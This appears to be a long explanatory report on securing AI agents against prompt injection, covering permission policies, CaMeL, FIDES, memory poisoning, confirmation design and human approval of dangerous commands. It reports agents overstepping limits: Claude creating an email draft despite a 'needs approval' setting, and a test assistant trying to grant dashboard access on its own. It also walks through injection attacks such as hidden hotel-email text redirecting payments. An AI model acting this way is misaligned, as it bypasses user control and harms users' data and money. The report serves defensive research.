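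These limits are also weaker than Progent's rules. SkillScope adds conditions to the skill's written instructions and splits some scripts into separate parts, but the agent's model still decides whether a request meets a condition and which part to run. Some of the remaining failures occurred because the agent overlooked the new condition among the skill's other instructions. A marketplace could use SkillScope to restrict skills before publishing them, but a policy outside the model would still have to block any action that must never happen.

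### Who writes the rules

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed systems in which permissions can vary between users. They give the example of a company that lets its agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule would frustrate someone who books through a specialist travel agency, yet it would be too loose for someone who never wants an agent to share a passport. The proposals let users express their wishes in different ways:

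| How users set the policy | Proposals |
|---|---|
| They don't, because the system predicts it from the request or other context | 5 |
| They describe it in ordinary language | 6 |
| They choose from fixed options, such as "always", "once" or "never" | 5 |
| They label data or tools, for example as private or public | 3 |
| They write structured rules | 2 |
| They write any rule they like, including program code | 1 |

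One proposal offers two of these methods, so it appears twice. The methods that are easier for users leave more for the software to work out. If a user writes "don't share anything private with hotels", the software has to determine whether a passport number on a booking form counts as private.

Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in the proposals: little effort for the user, rules with a formal basis, and deterministic enforcement, which always gives the same answer to the same call. Twelve proposals required little effort, eleven had formal rules, and twelve had deterministic enforcement, but none had all three. Of the twelve that required little effort, five had deterministic enforcement and two had formal rules.

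Michael and Roesner's survey cites the August 2025 version of Progent and classes it as a system in which users write the rules. In the version that Shi and colleagues now describe, a model writes the rules, a solver compares each update with the previous policy, and ordinary code enforces the result. This version arguably provides all three qualities, but the solver can't check whether the first policy matches what the user meant, so the system is formal only after that policy is set.

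Even a good policy may need to change, but only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users revise or withdraw a permission later, and two of those six allow it only between sessions. No proposal included a proof that its enforcement code works correctly.

The survey also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Most asked the user about individual actions, though sometimes a model decided instead. Their settings didn't always work as they appeared to. When permission to create email drafts was set to "Needs approval", Claude created a draft without asking and said it had inferred permission from the request. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. They found no way to set a permission policy in ChatGPT's agent mode, even though it controls a remote browser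 and could use it to reach Gmail.

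## How can an agent's powers be cut once it has read untrusted content?

The policy for the hotel booking still let the assistant make one payment of up to €600 to any payee, and hotel C's hidden text could cause the assistant to misuse that power. Removing the payment tool would prevent the misuse, but it would also prevent the booking. A designer can instead keep the tool and stop anything a stranger wrote from determining how the agent uses it.

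The guiding principle of *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. The principle also covers the agent's answers, since a link in an answer can leak data, as in EchoLeak. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on present models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so their six designs deliberately limit the tasks an agent can do.

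### Deciding the steps before reading

The strictest design is the action selector, in which the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A customer service agent built this way can send someone a link to their last order but can't read the order and comment on it. Context minimisation deletes the user's words from the model's input once the model has turned them into, say, a database query. This helps when the user has pasted text containing planted instructions into the request.

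In the less restrictive plan-then-execute approach, the agent writes a fixed list of tool calls from the request alone, then carries it out. If the user asks it to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", the plan is to read today's calendar and email the result to John's address. A stranger's calendar invitation can't add a step or change the recipient, because the agent fixed both before opening the calendar. But the agent writes the email after reading the calendar, so the invitation can change what John receives.

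A fixed list of tools can also allow more than it seems to. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Planted text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Similarly, hotel C's text could supply the payee for a payment already in the plan.

The map-reduce design works like the split hotel booking, in which a separate session read each quote and returned only a price. To collect this month's invoices, for example, a separate model reads each file and returns only a yes or no on whether it is an invoice, so a malicious file can at most be miscounted as one.

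### Separating the planner from the reader

The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, applies this separation more generally. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, passes data between them. Suppose the user wants to reply to an address given somewhere in a long message:

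1. The privileged model asks for the email address in the message.
2. The quarantined model reads the message and returns the address.
3. The orchestrator stores the address under a name such as `$VAR` and gives the privileged model only the name.
4. The privileged model asks to send an email to `$VAR`.
5. The orchestrator puts in the real address as it makes the call.

The privileged model never reads instructions contained in the message, even if they end up in `$VAR`, so they can't change which steps it chooses. An attacker can still corrupt the data used in those steps, for example by making the quarantined model return the wrong address, and the email will then go there.

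The sixth design, code-then-execute, has the privileged model write its plan as a program. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, works this way and also tracks the data.

### How CaMeL runs a request

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe CaMeL as a combination of the dual-model pattern with information-flow tracking, which labels each piece of data by its source and checks the labels before the data may affect an action. The privileged model writes in a restricted form of Python. A simplified program for the hotel booking might be:

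```python
quotes = search_mailbox("hotel quote")
offers = [read_offer(message) for message in quotes]
best = cheapest(offers)
if best.price < 600:
    pay_by_card(payee=best.account, amount=best.price)
```

CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the user's sentence and the list of tools, before anyone has opened an email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts running the program. It fetches the three messages and records where each came from and who may read it.
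3. At `read_offer`, the interpreter gives a message to the quarantined model, which returns the hotel's name, price and account in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter finds the lowest price. Whatever it works out from the emails keeps their sources, so `best` still counts as data from the hotels.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that looks at the call, its arguments and their sources, and then allows or denies it.

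Hotel C's hidden text can affect only the values returned in step 3. The program has no line that forwards a passport scan, and the model that could have written one never receives the email.

The policies restrict the values. For example, one policy for AgentDojo's banking tasks allows a password change only if the new password came from the user. Planted text might trick the quarantined model into returning a different password, but the interpreter would have recorded its source and would refuse the change.

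CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a program can do a lot of work before the interpreter blocks a late step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before any tool runs. It searches every path the program could take and reports any rule violation it finds to the privileged model, which can rewrite the program. It can also enforce rules about order, such as "no payment before the user has confirmed", and rules that something must eventually happen.

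CaMeLoT caught all seven deliberately unsafe plans in a test with a simulated security team's agent, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the test shows what the extension adds, not how often it would matter. CaMeLoT can't replace the later checks, because it reproduced only 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies. The other six depend on facts known only while the program runs, such as who has access to a shared file.

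### The label rule in FIDES

FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, gives every piece of data a label that software can compare. In the simplest version, the user's request is trusted (T) and a stranger's email is untrusted (U). A result takes the least trusted label among its inputs, and a tool call runs only if its labels meet the tool's requirements:

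```
Order:        T ⊑ U   (T is at least as trusted as U)

Combining:    ℓ(result) = ℓ(input 1) ⊔ ... ⊔ ℓ(input n)
              T ⊔ T = T      T ⊔ U = U      U ⊔ U = U

Checking:     the call f(a₁, ..., aₙ) runs only if
              ℓ(f) ⊑ π(f)  and  ℓ(aᵢ) ⊑ π(aᵢ) for every argument aᵢ
```

Here ℓ(aᵢ) is the label of an argument, and ℓ(f) is the label of everything the model had read when it chose the call. The policy sets π, the least trusted label allowed for the choice of call and for each argument. A messaging tool might require T for the choice to send and for the recipient, but accept U for the text. The agent could then send a summary of a web page to a colleague the user named, but not to an address it found on the page.

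If an ordinary agent follows this rule, reading a single email cuts its powers for the rest of the session. The model's input now includes untrusted text, and the software can't determine which part of the input led to a particular choice, so it labels every later choice U. The agent can then no longer use any tool that requires a trusted choice.

FIDES keeps an agent from losing these powers unnecessarily. When a tool returns something less trusted than what the planning model has read so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model extract something from it. It can also read the variable's contents, but from then on its choices are untrusted. CaMeL's privileged model has to write every branch of its program in advance, whereas the planning model in FIDES can decide as it goes whether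 reading something is worth losing powers.

Labels can also include a value's type. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so a policy might let an untrusted yes or no affect an action, but not untrusted free text. L3M uses three fixed words for the same reason.

Other labels protect private data by listing who may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The agent can send the summary only if every recipient is on that list. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also lets a message through if the agent decided to send it before reading anything untrusted, because the user then presumably wanted it sent.

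This rule can distinguish the two uses of the passport details in the hotel example. The agent may give the passport number to the hotel it books if it planned to do so from the start and the hotel's address came from a trusted source. If hotel C's email prompted the agent to share the number, that choice is untrusted, and the hotel is not on the list of parties allowed to read it.

### The hotel booking under the label rule

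Suppose the payment tool requires T for the choice to pay, the payee and the amount, and the assistant keeps the emails in variables:

| Action | Choice of action | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox for hotel quotes | T | T | Runs |
| Forward the passport scan | None, because the planning model never reads C's text | | Never becomes a tool call |
| Pay €480 to the account in C's hidden text | T | Payee and amount U | Refused |
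| Pay €480 to the account in B's quote | T | Payee and amount U | Refused |

The rule blocks both of C's instructions, but it also blocks the payment the user wanted, because B's account number and the attacker's both came from emails and have the same label. The assistant would have to ask the user to approve the payment.

To avoid asking, a designer can again take the account numbers from a booking site the user already trusts. The emails then determine only which of the three hotels to pay and how much. With FIDES's types, the policy could accept an untrusted choice from a list of three hotels and an untrusted number below 600. The attacker's account number can no longer enter the call, and hotel B receives its €480.

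Hotel C would still get the booking by listing a false price of €450. The quarantined model correctly returns 450, the software picks the lowest of the three prices, and the assistant pays hotel C's real account. The payment is under €600, so every check passes.

### Why tracking can't catch a false price

The label on a price would give C's email as the source whether the price was true or false. A rule that checks only a value's source, type and size must either accept both €450 and an honest price of €470 or refuse both. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in their own system, where trust "denotes provenance and authorization, not factual correctness".

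Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, explain which failures tracking can prevent. They argue that a secure agent needs four properties:

| Property | What it requires | CaMeL's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action follows from an instruction by the user | Full |
| Data flow integrity | Data reaches only the places its source allows | Full |
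| Judgment integrity | Irrelevant or manipulative text doesn't change the agent's decisions | None |
| Tool integrity | Tools do only what their descriptions promise | None |

These ratings are based on an analysis of the design, not on new attacks against it. The full marks also depend on the policies being right.

Judgment is harder to protect because the agent often has to read the untrusted material to do its job. Qu and colleagues use the example of an agent that reviews a scientific paper. If the paper claims that leading experts consider it the best in its field, the agent may give it a better review even though the paper contains no instruction. They define judgment integrity with a formula:

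```
J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)
```

An agent's decision J depends on the user's request q and the material d that it reads. Adding text δ to that material should not change the decision if it would not change a correct reader's answer.

The formula covers only one of the two ways hotel C could cheat. If C's quote lists €610 and hidden text makes the quarantined model report €450, the agent's judgment has failed, because a careful reader would still have answered €610. If the quote itself falsely lists €450, a careful reader would also choose hotel C, so even an agent with perfect judgment integrity would book the wrong hotel.

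Catching the lie requires evidence from another source, such as the price on the booking site. Tracking can at least identify when such evidence is needed, because the software records that the €450 came only from hotel C. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing users where data came from when an agent asks for approval.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases (*AgentDojo*, 2024). *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the tasks take place in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace, and that the planted text appears where strangers could plausibly write, such as in an email. After each run, code checks whether the email was sent or the money was transferred, so the score doesn't depend on a model's opinion.

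FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark when its policy checks were on. Hiding data in variables was not enough by itself, since practical attacks got through every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, when policy checks were off. With the checks on, FIDES completed on average 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both ran on GPT-4o, and 16% more on o1, an early reasoning model. When neither agent had policy checks, FIDES's extra machinery led it to complete 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent.

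Kolluri and colleagues measured how often agents need a person's approval. They built Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the planning model knows the labels and each tool's requirements, so it can look for a plan that stays within the rules. These are averages over five runs with o3-mini and no attacks:

| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
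|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic with labels, asks only when a call fails the check | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks with 19.2 approvals, and FIDES completed 75.7% with 36.8. The basic agent has to ask for approval so often that it scores poorly in the first column, so the table doesn't compare these designs with an agent that acts without asking. Earlier papers did, and Kolluri and colleagues say the comparison showed losses of up to 30% in completed tasks. They consider it unfair because an agent without protection needs somebody to watch it, but how fair it is depends on whether the user would watch.

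The evidence on CaMeL is mixed. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks and completes about as many tasks as an agent without it. In a more recent test by Nikolaou and colleagues, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, CaMeL completed only 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22 others, neither CaMeL nor CaMeLoT blocked the program, but it didn't do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might fix. Both systems blocked another 17 tasks even though there were no attacks. The researchers didn't run the same model without CaMeL, so it's unclear how many tasks the model would have completed by itself.

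The rule itself causes some of these refusals. Nikolaou and colleagues' sample program finds Bob's email address in a Slack channel and sends him the time of a meeting. A policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the message, even if the address is correct.

AgentDojo's attacks are fairly simple, as its developers acknowledge. Their simplicity matters less for these designs than for detectors, because rewording an attack doesn't change its label. An attacker would instead look for a wrong label or a policy that allows too much, and a standard set of attacks doesn't test well for either.

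### When the agent has to look before it can plan

These designs work best when the agent can choose its steps without reading untrusted content. For example, an agent can plan how to send the latest three emails to a colleague without reading them, but it can't plan how to do everything on an emailed to-do list until it has read the list.

When an email contains a list of tasks, Prudentia asks the user to vouch for the email before the planning model opens it. If ten tasks each need a protected tool, the user makes one decision instead of ten. But this makes that decision riskier, because vouching for the email also means vouching for any text hidden in it.

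The problem was worse on AgentDyn, the more open-ended benchmark on which Progent also did badly. Jiang and colleagues cite the AgentDyn developers' finding that CaMeL completed none of the tasks. The tests were automated, so CaMeL might complete some of the tasks with a user present to answer its requests for confirmation.

Browser agents face this difficulty at almost every step, because they look at a page to choose the next click. Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Prudentia replaced text written by the sites' users with variables but left buttons and text boxes visible. Attacks diverted a basic agent in 14.6% to 29.2% of GitLab cases and 36.1% to 61.1% of Reddit cases, depending on the model. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent.

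But the user only ever asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither requires reading what other people wrote. An agent choosing a hotel room on a website must read the descriptions. Under Prudentia's rules, its later clicks and typing would need approval, unless the user had vouched for the page or a quarantined model could do the reading. The parts of the Reddit and GitLab pages that came from strangers were also easy to identify. On an unfamiliar shop's website, the seller may have written everything, including the words on the buttons.

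CaMeL and FIDES also assume that tools perform recognisable operations, but a click doesn't by itself identify the operation it performs. Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, a system that checks the requests a browser sends to a website. Posting a comment may take several clicks, but the browser eventually sends a request to post it, and the website's developers can specify what that request does. Working out which requests to allow from a user's sentence remains an open problem.

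### Untrusted content in memory

Cutting an agent's powers for one session doesn't help if the untrusted content carries over to the next. Jiang and colleagues describe Trojan Hippo, a set of attacks in which planted text enters an agent's memory through a single tool result and does nothing until a later session. By then the user may be asking about something unrelated, and the agent reads the text as one of its own notes.

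Qu and colleagues' data flow integrity therefore requires labels to stay with any data that the agent saves.

Jiang and colleagues' system, PerMIT, hides untrusted memories from the planning model much as FIDES hides tool results. A quarantined model searches the memory and returns a reference to what it found. Before a stored value can reach a sensitive tool, someone has to approve it at a gate that shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. The researchers proved that an untrusted value can't reach such a tool any other way, and verified the proof with a proof-checking program. No attack succeeded in their tests on Trojan Hippo.

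The proof's guarantee depends entirely on the decision at the gate, which either a person or a language model can make. An approval covers one exact value for one tool, but it carries over to other tasks and doesn't expire, which the user might not expect. If the user approves hotel B's account number for a payment, the assistant can use that number in later payments without asking again.

Untrusted content can also persist within a long conversation or pass between agents. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, which maps how information has passed between agents, tools and databases over several rounds of conversation and applies fixed rules to the paths on that map. No attack succeeded in its developers' tests, which included AgentDojo. The developers assumed that the tools were honest and that agents exceed their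 task only when an attacker prompts them to.

### Obstacles to everyday use

Somebody has to write a policy for every tool, which Qu and colleagues consider impractical for agents that can install thousands of skills from strangers. Labelling the data can also be difficult. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that a calendar event's description may be trustworthy if the user wrote it but not if a guest did, and the software may have to open the event to determine who wrote it.

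The interpreter is another possible weak point. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that some Python features, such as errors that change the course of a program, make it hard to follow where information goes. It recommends a simpler language designed for security. FIDES has a narrower gap because it tracks data that the agent copies from one place to another, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If an assistant looks up a clinic's opening hours only when its user's calendar shows an appointment there, the clinic's website could learn about the appointment from the visit. FIDES's developers, Costa and colleagues, accept such leaks because they decided that blocking them would make agents too restricted to be useful.

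Products have mostly relied on asking the user to approve actions. In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues listed OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Computer Use and GitHub Copilot as agents that depend on human confirmation before consequential actions. In the code editor they describe, Copilot Chat could run read-only tools by itself but needed approval for the others. Google has adopted part of CaMeL's approach in Chrome, whose alignment critic was partly inspired by it.

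The code for CaMeL and FIDES is public, so a company can try either without waiting for a finished product. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend starting with agents built for a single application. An agent that only collects invoices and emails them to the accounts department needs few policies, and its steps rarely depend on what an invoice says. A general assistant that has to read a page before it knows what to do next will still need someone to approve many of its actions.

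## When should an agent stop and ask, and what should it show?

In the hotel booking, tracking where each value came from still left the user to decide whether to pay €480 to an account number taken from an email. It makes sense for the assistant to ask at that point. It makes less sense to ask before opening each quote, because people pay less attention after approving many harmless actions (approval fatigue). A designer therefore has to choose which actions need confirmation and make sure that a "yes" covers only what the user saw.

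### Which actions deserve a question

OpenAI sorted the actions of Operator, an early browser agent that later became part of ChatGPT, by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. The *Operator System Card* gives the example of buying shoes. Searching for a pair does no harm, but ordering the wrong pair is a nuisance, so OpenAI required safeguards before the agent completed a purchase.

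The most useful test is still whether the user can undo the action. An agent can draft a reply without asking, but it should ask before permanently deleting hotel C's message. It should also ask before spending money, even when a refund is possible, because getting one takes effort and may fail.

It is harder to decide when an agent should ask before disclosing data. Users can't take back a passport number once a stranger has it, and a website can read what the agent types into a form before the agent submits it. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* therefore treats typing sensitive data into a form, or opening a web address that contains it, as sending the data, so the agent has to ask before doing either.

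An agent can also check whether an action uses one of the user's logins or involves a person or website the user never named. In the Comet attack, the user asked for a summary of a Reddit thread, and the agent went to Gmail. Opening a mailbox costs nothing and changes little, so the tests for money and irreversibility would not have prompted a question. Asking about the login or the unexpected site could have stopped the agent before it read the code.

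OpenAI's guide sorts actions into three levels:

| What the agent should do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Hand over to the user | The final step of changing a password; getting past a browser's security warning |
| Ask immediately before acting | Payments, messages, deletions, changes to sharing settings, installing newly downloaded software |
| Rely on the original request, if it clearly allows the action | Logging in to a site the user asked to visit; uploading files; sending sensitive data for a use the user specifically approved |

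Only the user's own instructions count as permission, not text in an email, on a web page or in a document the user pasted in, however urgent it sounds. The hotel payment belongs in the middle row, so the assistant should ask before paying, even though the user told it to book.

### How Chrome and ChatGPT choose

Chrome uses both a fixed rule and a model's judgement to decide when to ask the user. Parker explains that ordinary code checks each destination against a list of sensitive sites, such as banks and sites with medical information, and asks the user before the agent opens one. Chrome also asks before it signs in with Google Password Manager, which doesn't show the model any passwords. The agent "will try to pause" before purchases, messages and other consequential actions.

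Michael and Roesner found no permission settings in ChatGPT's agent mode. OpenAI has since withdrawn that mode, according to its *ChatGPT agent*, and directs users to ChatGPT Work, which can operate a browser on a remote computer. Under the current rules for that browser, given in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the user can have ChatGPT ask about every new website, ask only about those that seem unsafe, or never ask, which OpenAI advises against.

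| Event | Chrome | ChatGPT's cloud browser |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a website | Asks if the site is on the sensitive list | Asks about each new site by default |
| Signing in | Asks before using Google Password Manager | Has the user enter the password in a separate form |
| Booking or paying | Tries to pause, then asks or has the user finish | Asks in the chat |

Permission to visit a site does not include permission to pay there, so ChatGPT should still ask before making a booking, even if the user lets it open any website. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a similar default for new sites on the user's own computer. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that ChatGPT also asks immediately before it sends sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the site or the task. This rule is stricter than OpenAI's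 advice to developers, which accepts specific consent in the original request.

Different rules apply when ChatGPT uses a connected app, such as a mail service, without going through a browser. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists up to four settings: ask about everything, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, or allow all actions. Users can't make the last one the default for a whole account, but they may be able to choose it for a single app.

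Chrome's fixed list will catch every visit to a listed bank, even if a planted comment has manipulated the model. But a small hotel's payment page is unlikely to be on the list, so the user depends on software recognising that the next click will spend money. Google warns that the agent may complete a purchase without permission, and OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "is designed to" ask. A payment tool that will not run without the user's confirmation gives a firmer guarantee, but on many websites an agent has no such tool and can only click buttons.

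### A poor and a good confirmation

Suppose hotel C's hidden text has persuaded the assistant to pay a different account, and the user sees this:

```
Your hotel booking is almost done.

[ Continue ]    [ Always allow ]
```

The user can tell that a booking is under way, which they already knew. The message would be the same if the assistant were paying hotel B, paying the attacker or adding a breakfast nobody ordered. A more useful confirmation of the same payment might be:

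```
Pay €480.00 from your card ending 2291?

Account           ending 7730, held by R. Voss
Account from      email sent by Hotel C
Paid before       never
Data sent         your name; no attachments
Can you undo it?  no
Valid for         this payment only, until 14:10

[ Pay €480.00 ]    [ Cancel ]
```

A user who expects to pay hotel B can now see a stranger's name and an account number that came from a different hotel. An added breakfast would show up as a higher amount, and a passport scan would appear under the data sent. Only a system that tracks where data came from can fill in the "account from" line, and the payment service has to supply the account holder's name.

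The confirmation still can't expose hotel C's false price, because every line would be correct if the assistant paid hotel C's real account.

### What makes the answer count

The confirmation has to come from software the agent cannot alter. If the model writes the question, text planted by an attacker can influence the wording, and a hijacked assistant might call the attacker's account "Hotel B". The software should take the amount, recipient and attachments directly from the tool call it is about to run. OpenAI's guide also warns of web page elements that imitate messages from the user or the system, so the confirmation should appear in a part of the screen where web pages cannot draw.

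The agent also must not be able to answer its own approval requests. This is hard to prevent when an agent controls a whole desktop, because it can click any button on the screen. Approval on the user's phone would avoid the problem, provided the agent has no access to the phone. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product leader Vivek Vuppala argues that a record of approval is meaningless if the agent can press the button itself.

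Vuppala illustrates the remaining requirements with an employee, Emily, who asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. When she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. The permission expires if the agent doesn't use it. The system that receives the request compares it with the record and accepts it only once. A request for a different dashboard or level of access requires a new confirmation.

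The same rules would suit the hotel booking. If city tax were added, the assistant would need a new approval as well as a new token. If the payment succeeds but the reply gets lost, the assistant may try again. In Vuppala's design, an identical retry returns the original result, so the user would not pay twice.

Matching an action to its approval is harder when the action is a click. OpenAI's current sample code for browser agents checks a click before approving it, then checks again just before making it, because the page may have changed in between. If the approved button is no longer at the click location, the code does not click. Without the second check, a page could put a different button under the pointer after the approval.

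Even a valid confirmation can't give the agent powers that the user lacks. Vuppala's team once tested an assistant that was supposed to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to grant the access directly, without being told to. Vuppala now recommends a design in which the application rejects such a call, because the user agreed only to ask for access, and only the designated approver can grant it.

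### Why "allow once, run many times" fails

Many products offer to remember an approval. NVIDIA's security testers advise against this because an attacker can later exploit a legitimate approval. For example, a user may have a good reason to let a coding agent edit a file once, even though the computer runs that file automatically. If the software remembers the approval, planted text can later make the agent add malicious code to the same file without the user being asked again. NVIDIA therefore recommends asking the user to confirm every action that would break the sandbox's rules, each time it comes up.

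A remembered approval typically covers a whole tool or website, though the user had only one action in mind. "Always allow payments" might seem reasonable to someone looking at hotel B's correct account number, but it would also allow a payment to the attacker's account the following week. By then the agent may have read something malicious.

Products restrict these options to some extent. ChatGPT doesn't offer "Always allow" for app actions that need an additional safety review, or to members of employer-managed workspaces. Signing in to a website works more like a remembered approval. In the cloud browser, the login stays active for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. A user who signs in to compare electricity tariffs therefore leaves the account open to the next task.

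Asking every time adds to approval fatigue. NVIDIA tries to reduce the number of questions by pre-approving ordinary work in the project folder and a few specific operations outside it. The user then decides only the cases that no rule allows or forbids.

### When to use a passkey or hand over

For riskier actions, Vuppala recommends a confirmation that the agent cannot produce, such as a fingerprint or a passkey. A passkey is a cryptographic key that the user's device will use only after the user unlocks it. Such a confirmation is good evidence that a person was present, but not that the person read the question. Also, if the service doesn't tie the passkey's response to the exact payee and amount, software could attach the response to a different payment.

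In a handover, the agent stops and the user performs the step. This works best for secrets and for commitments the user should make personally. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says the agent may hand over to the user to finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. A screenshot in Google's *The new era of browsing* shows the assistant stopping at an Expedia booking and asking the user to take over.

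ChatGPT uses a partial handover for passwords. The user types them into a secure form that sends them directly to the remote browser without exposing them to the model. A separate model first checks the sign-in request for phishing, and the user can inspect the real page before continuing.

After a handover, the user sees the payment page itself rather than a description of it. The user still has to read the page, because the agent may already have filled in the wrong account. The browser controls also have to work when the user takes over. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reported that, in an August 2026 test, ChatGPT sometimes asked the reviewer to take over a browser whose controls had frozen.

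### Asking about the plan, each action or the last step

An agent can ask for approval of its plan before it starts. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes this for the older version of the browser extension's side panel. In manual mode, Claude lists the websites it wants to use and its approach, and after the user approves, it works alone within that plan. It still asks before downloading a file or entering sensitive information. Reviewing the plan lets the user notice an irrelevant website before the agent reads anything on it. But a plan for the hotel booking could only specify "pay the cheapest hotel", because nobody would know the payee or the price yet.

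By default, the newer panel lets an automatic check decide most cases, but in manual mode Claude asks before each action. Claude can't make purchases in either panel, so the user would always have to pay the hotel.

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* also recommends requiring approval for every operation, including reads, when an agent uses tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. In the hotel example, the user would be asked once about the search, three times about the emails and once about the payment. The payment question is the important one, but it comes after four that the user could safely have approved without looking.

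If the agent asked only before making changes, it would ask only about the payment. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* requires approval before an agent creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside service. ChatGPT's workspace agents, which companies build for their staff, also need approval for such actions by default, but the builder can change this, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*. These rules don't cover actions that look like reading but disclose information, such as opening a web address that contains private data.

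OpenAI's *Computer use* guide recommends doing all the safe work first and asking immediately before the risky step. By then the confirmation can show the real payee and price. An agent may combine several risky actions in one question if they are all about to happen and their details are clear, but it shouldn't include vague future steps. However, a task can have more than one irreversible step. If the agent has to enter a passport number in hotel B's form before paying, asking only at payment is too late to keep the number private.

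For the hotel, the most useful combination is a short plan that limits the websites and tools, followed by a question before each disclosure or payment. A user could skip the plan if a permission policy already sets those limits. Skipping the later questions is riskier, because the details that reveal an attack usually don't exist yet when the user approves the plan.

### Can a person stay involved at every step?

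US officials disagreed about whether a person must always be involved at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human must always be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited support from contractors. He wanted agents to do the work and report back, while agencies restricted their privileges and monitored them continuously.

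Phogat's position is stronger when an action is irreversible. Once an agent has sent personal records to the wrong address, neither a report nor the "kill switch" that another speaker, Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal, wanted staff to have can prevent the harm. An agency that handles law enforcement data has good reason to have someone check before anything leaves its network.

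Rojas's argument is stronger for routine work. If an agent sorts hundreds of documents and staff can easily correct its mistakes, approving each step would use up much of the time the agent was meant to save. He still favored limits on agents, and said he wouldn't want to give one his own privileges. But his approach also needs staff to read the reports and respond to what the monitoring finds.

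## Do people catch harmful actions when they are asked?

Phogat's case for keeping a person in the loop depends on that person noticing when an action is harmful. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 people each had one chance to stop a dangerous command, and most approved it.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor recruited paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers answered permission prompts while working in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of one routine prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation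 concerned this prompt.

The testers blocked the command 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic also put the same commands to auto mode, in which an action reviewer (a second model) approves or blocks what the agent proposes. The reviewer blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic gives the number of commands that only the reviewer or only the tester blocked, and the other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
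|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 harmful commands that the reviewer allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943, six more than the reviewer alone. Even this small gain assumes that the testers would have been just as careful if they had known that a reviewer had already checked the command.

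People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed level. This drop fits the approval fatigue that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes to frequent prompts. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since people approved most dangerous commands even early in a session.

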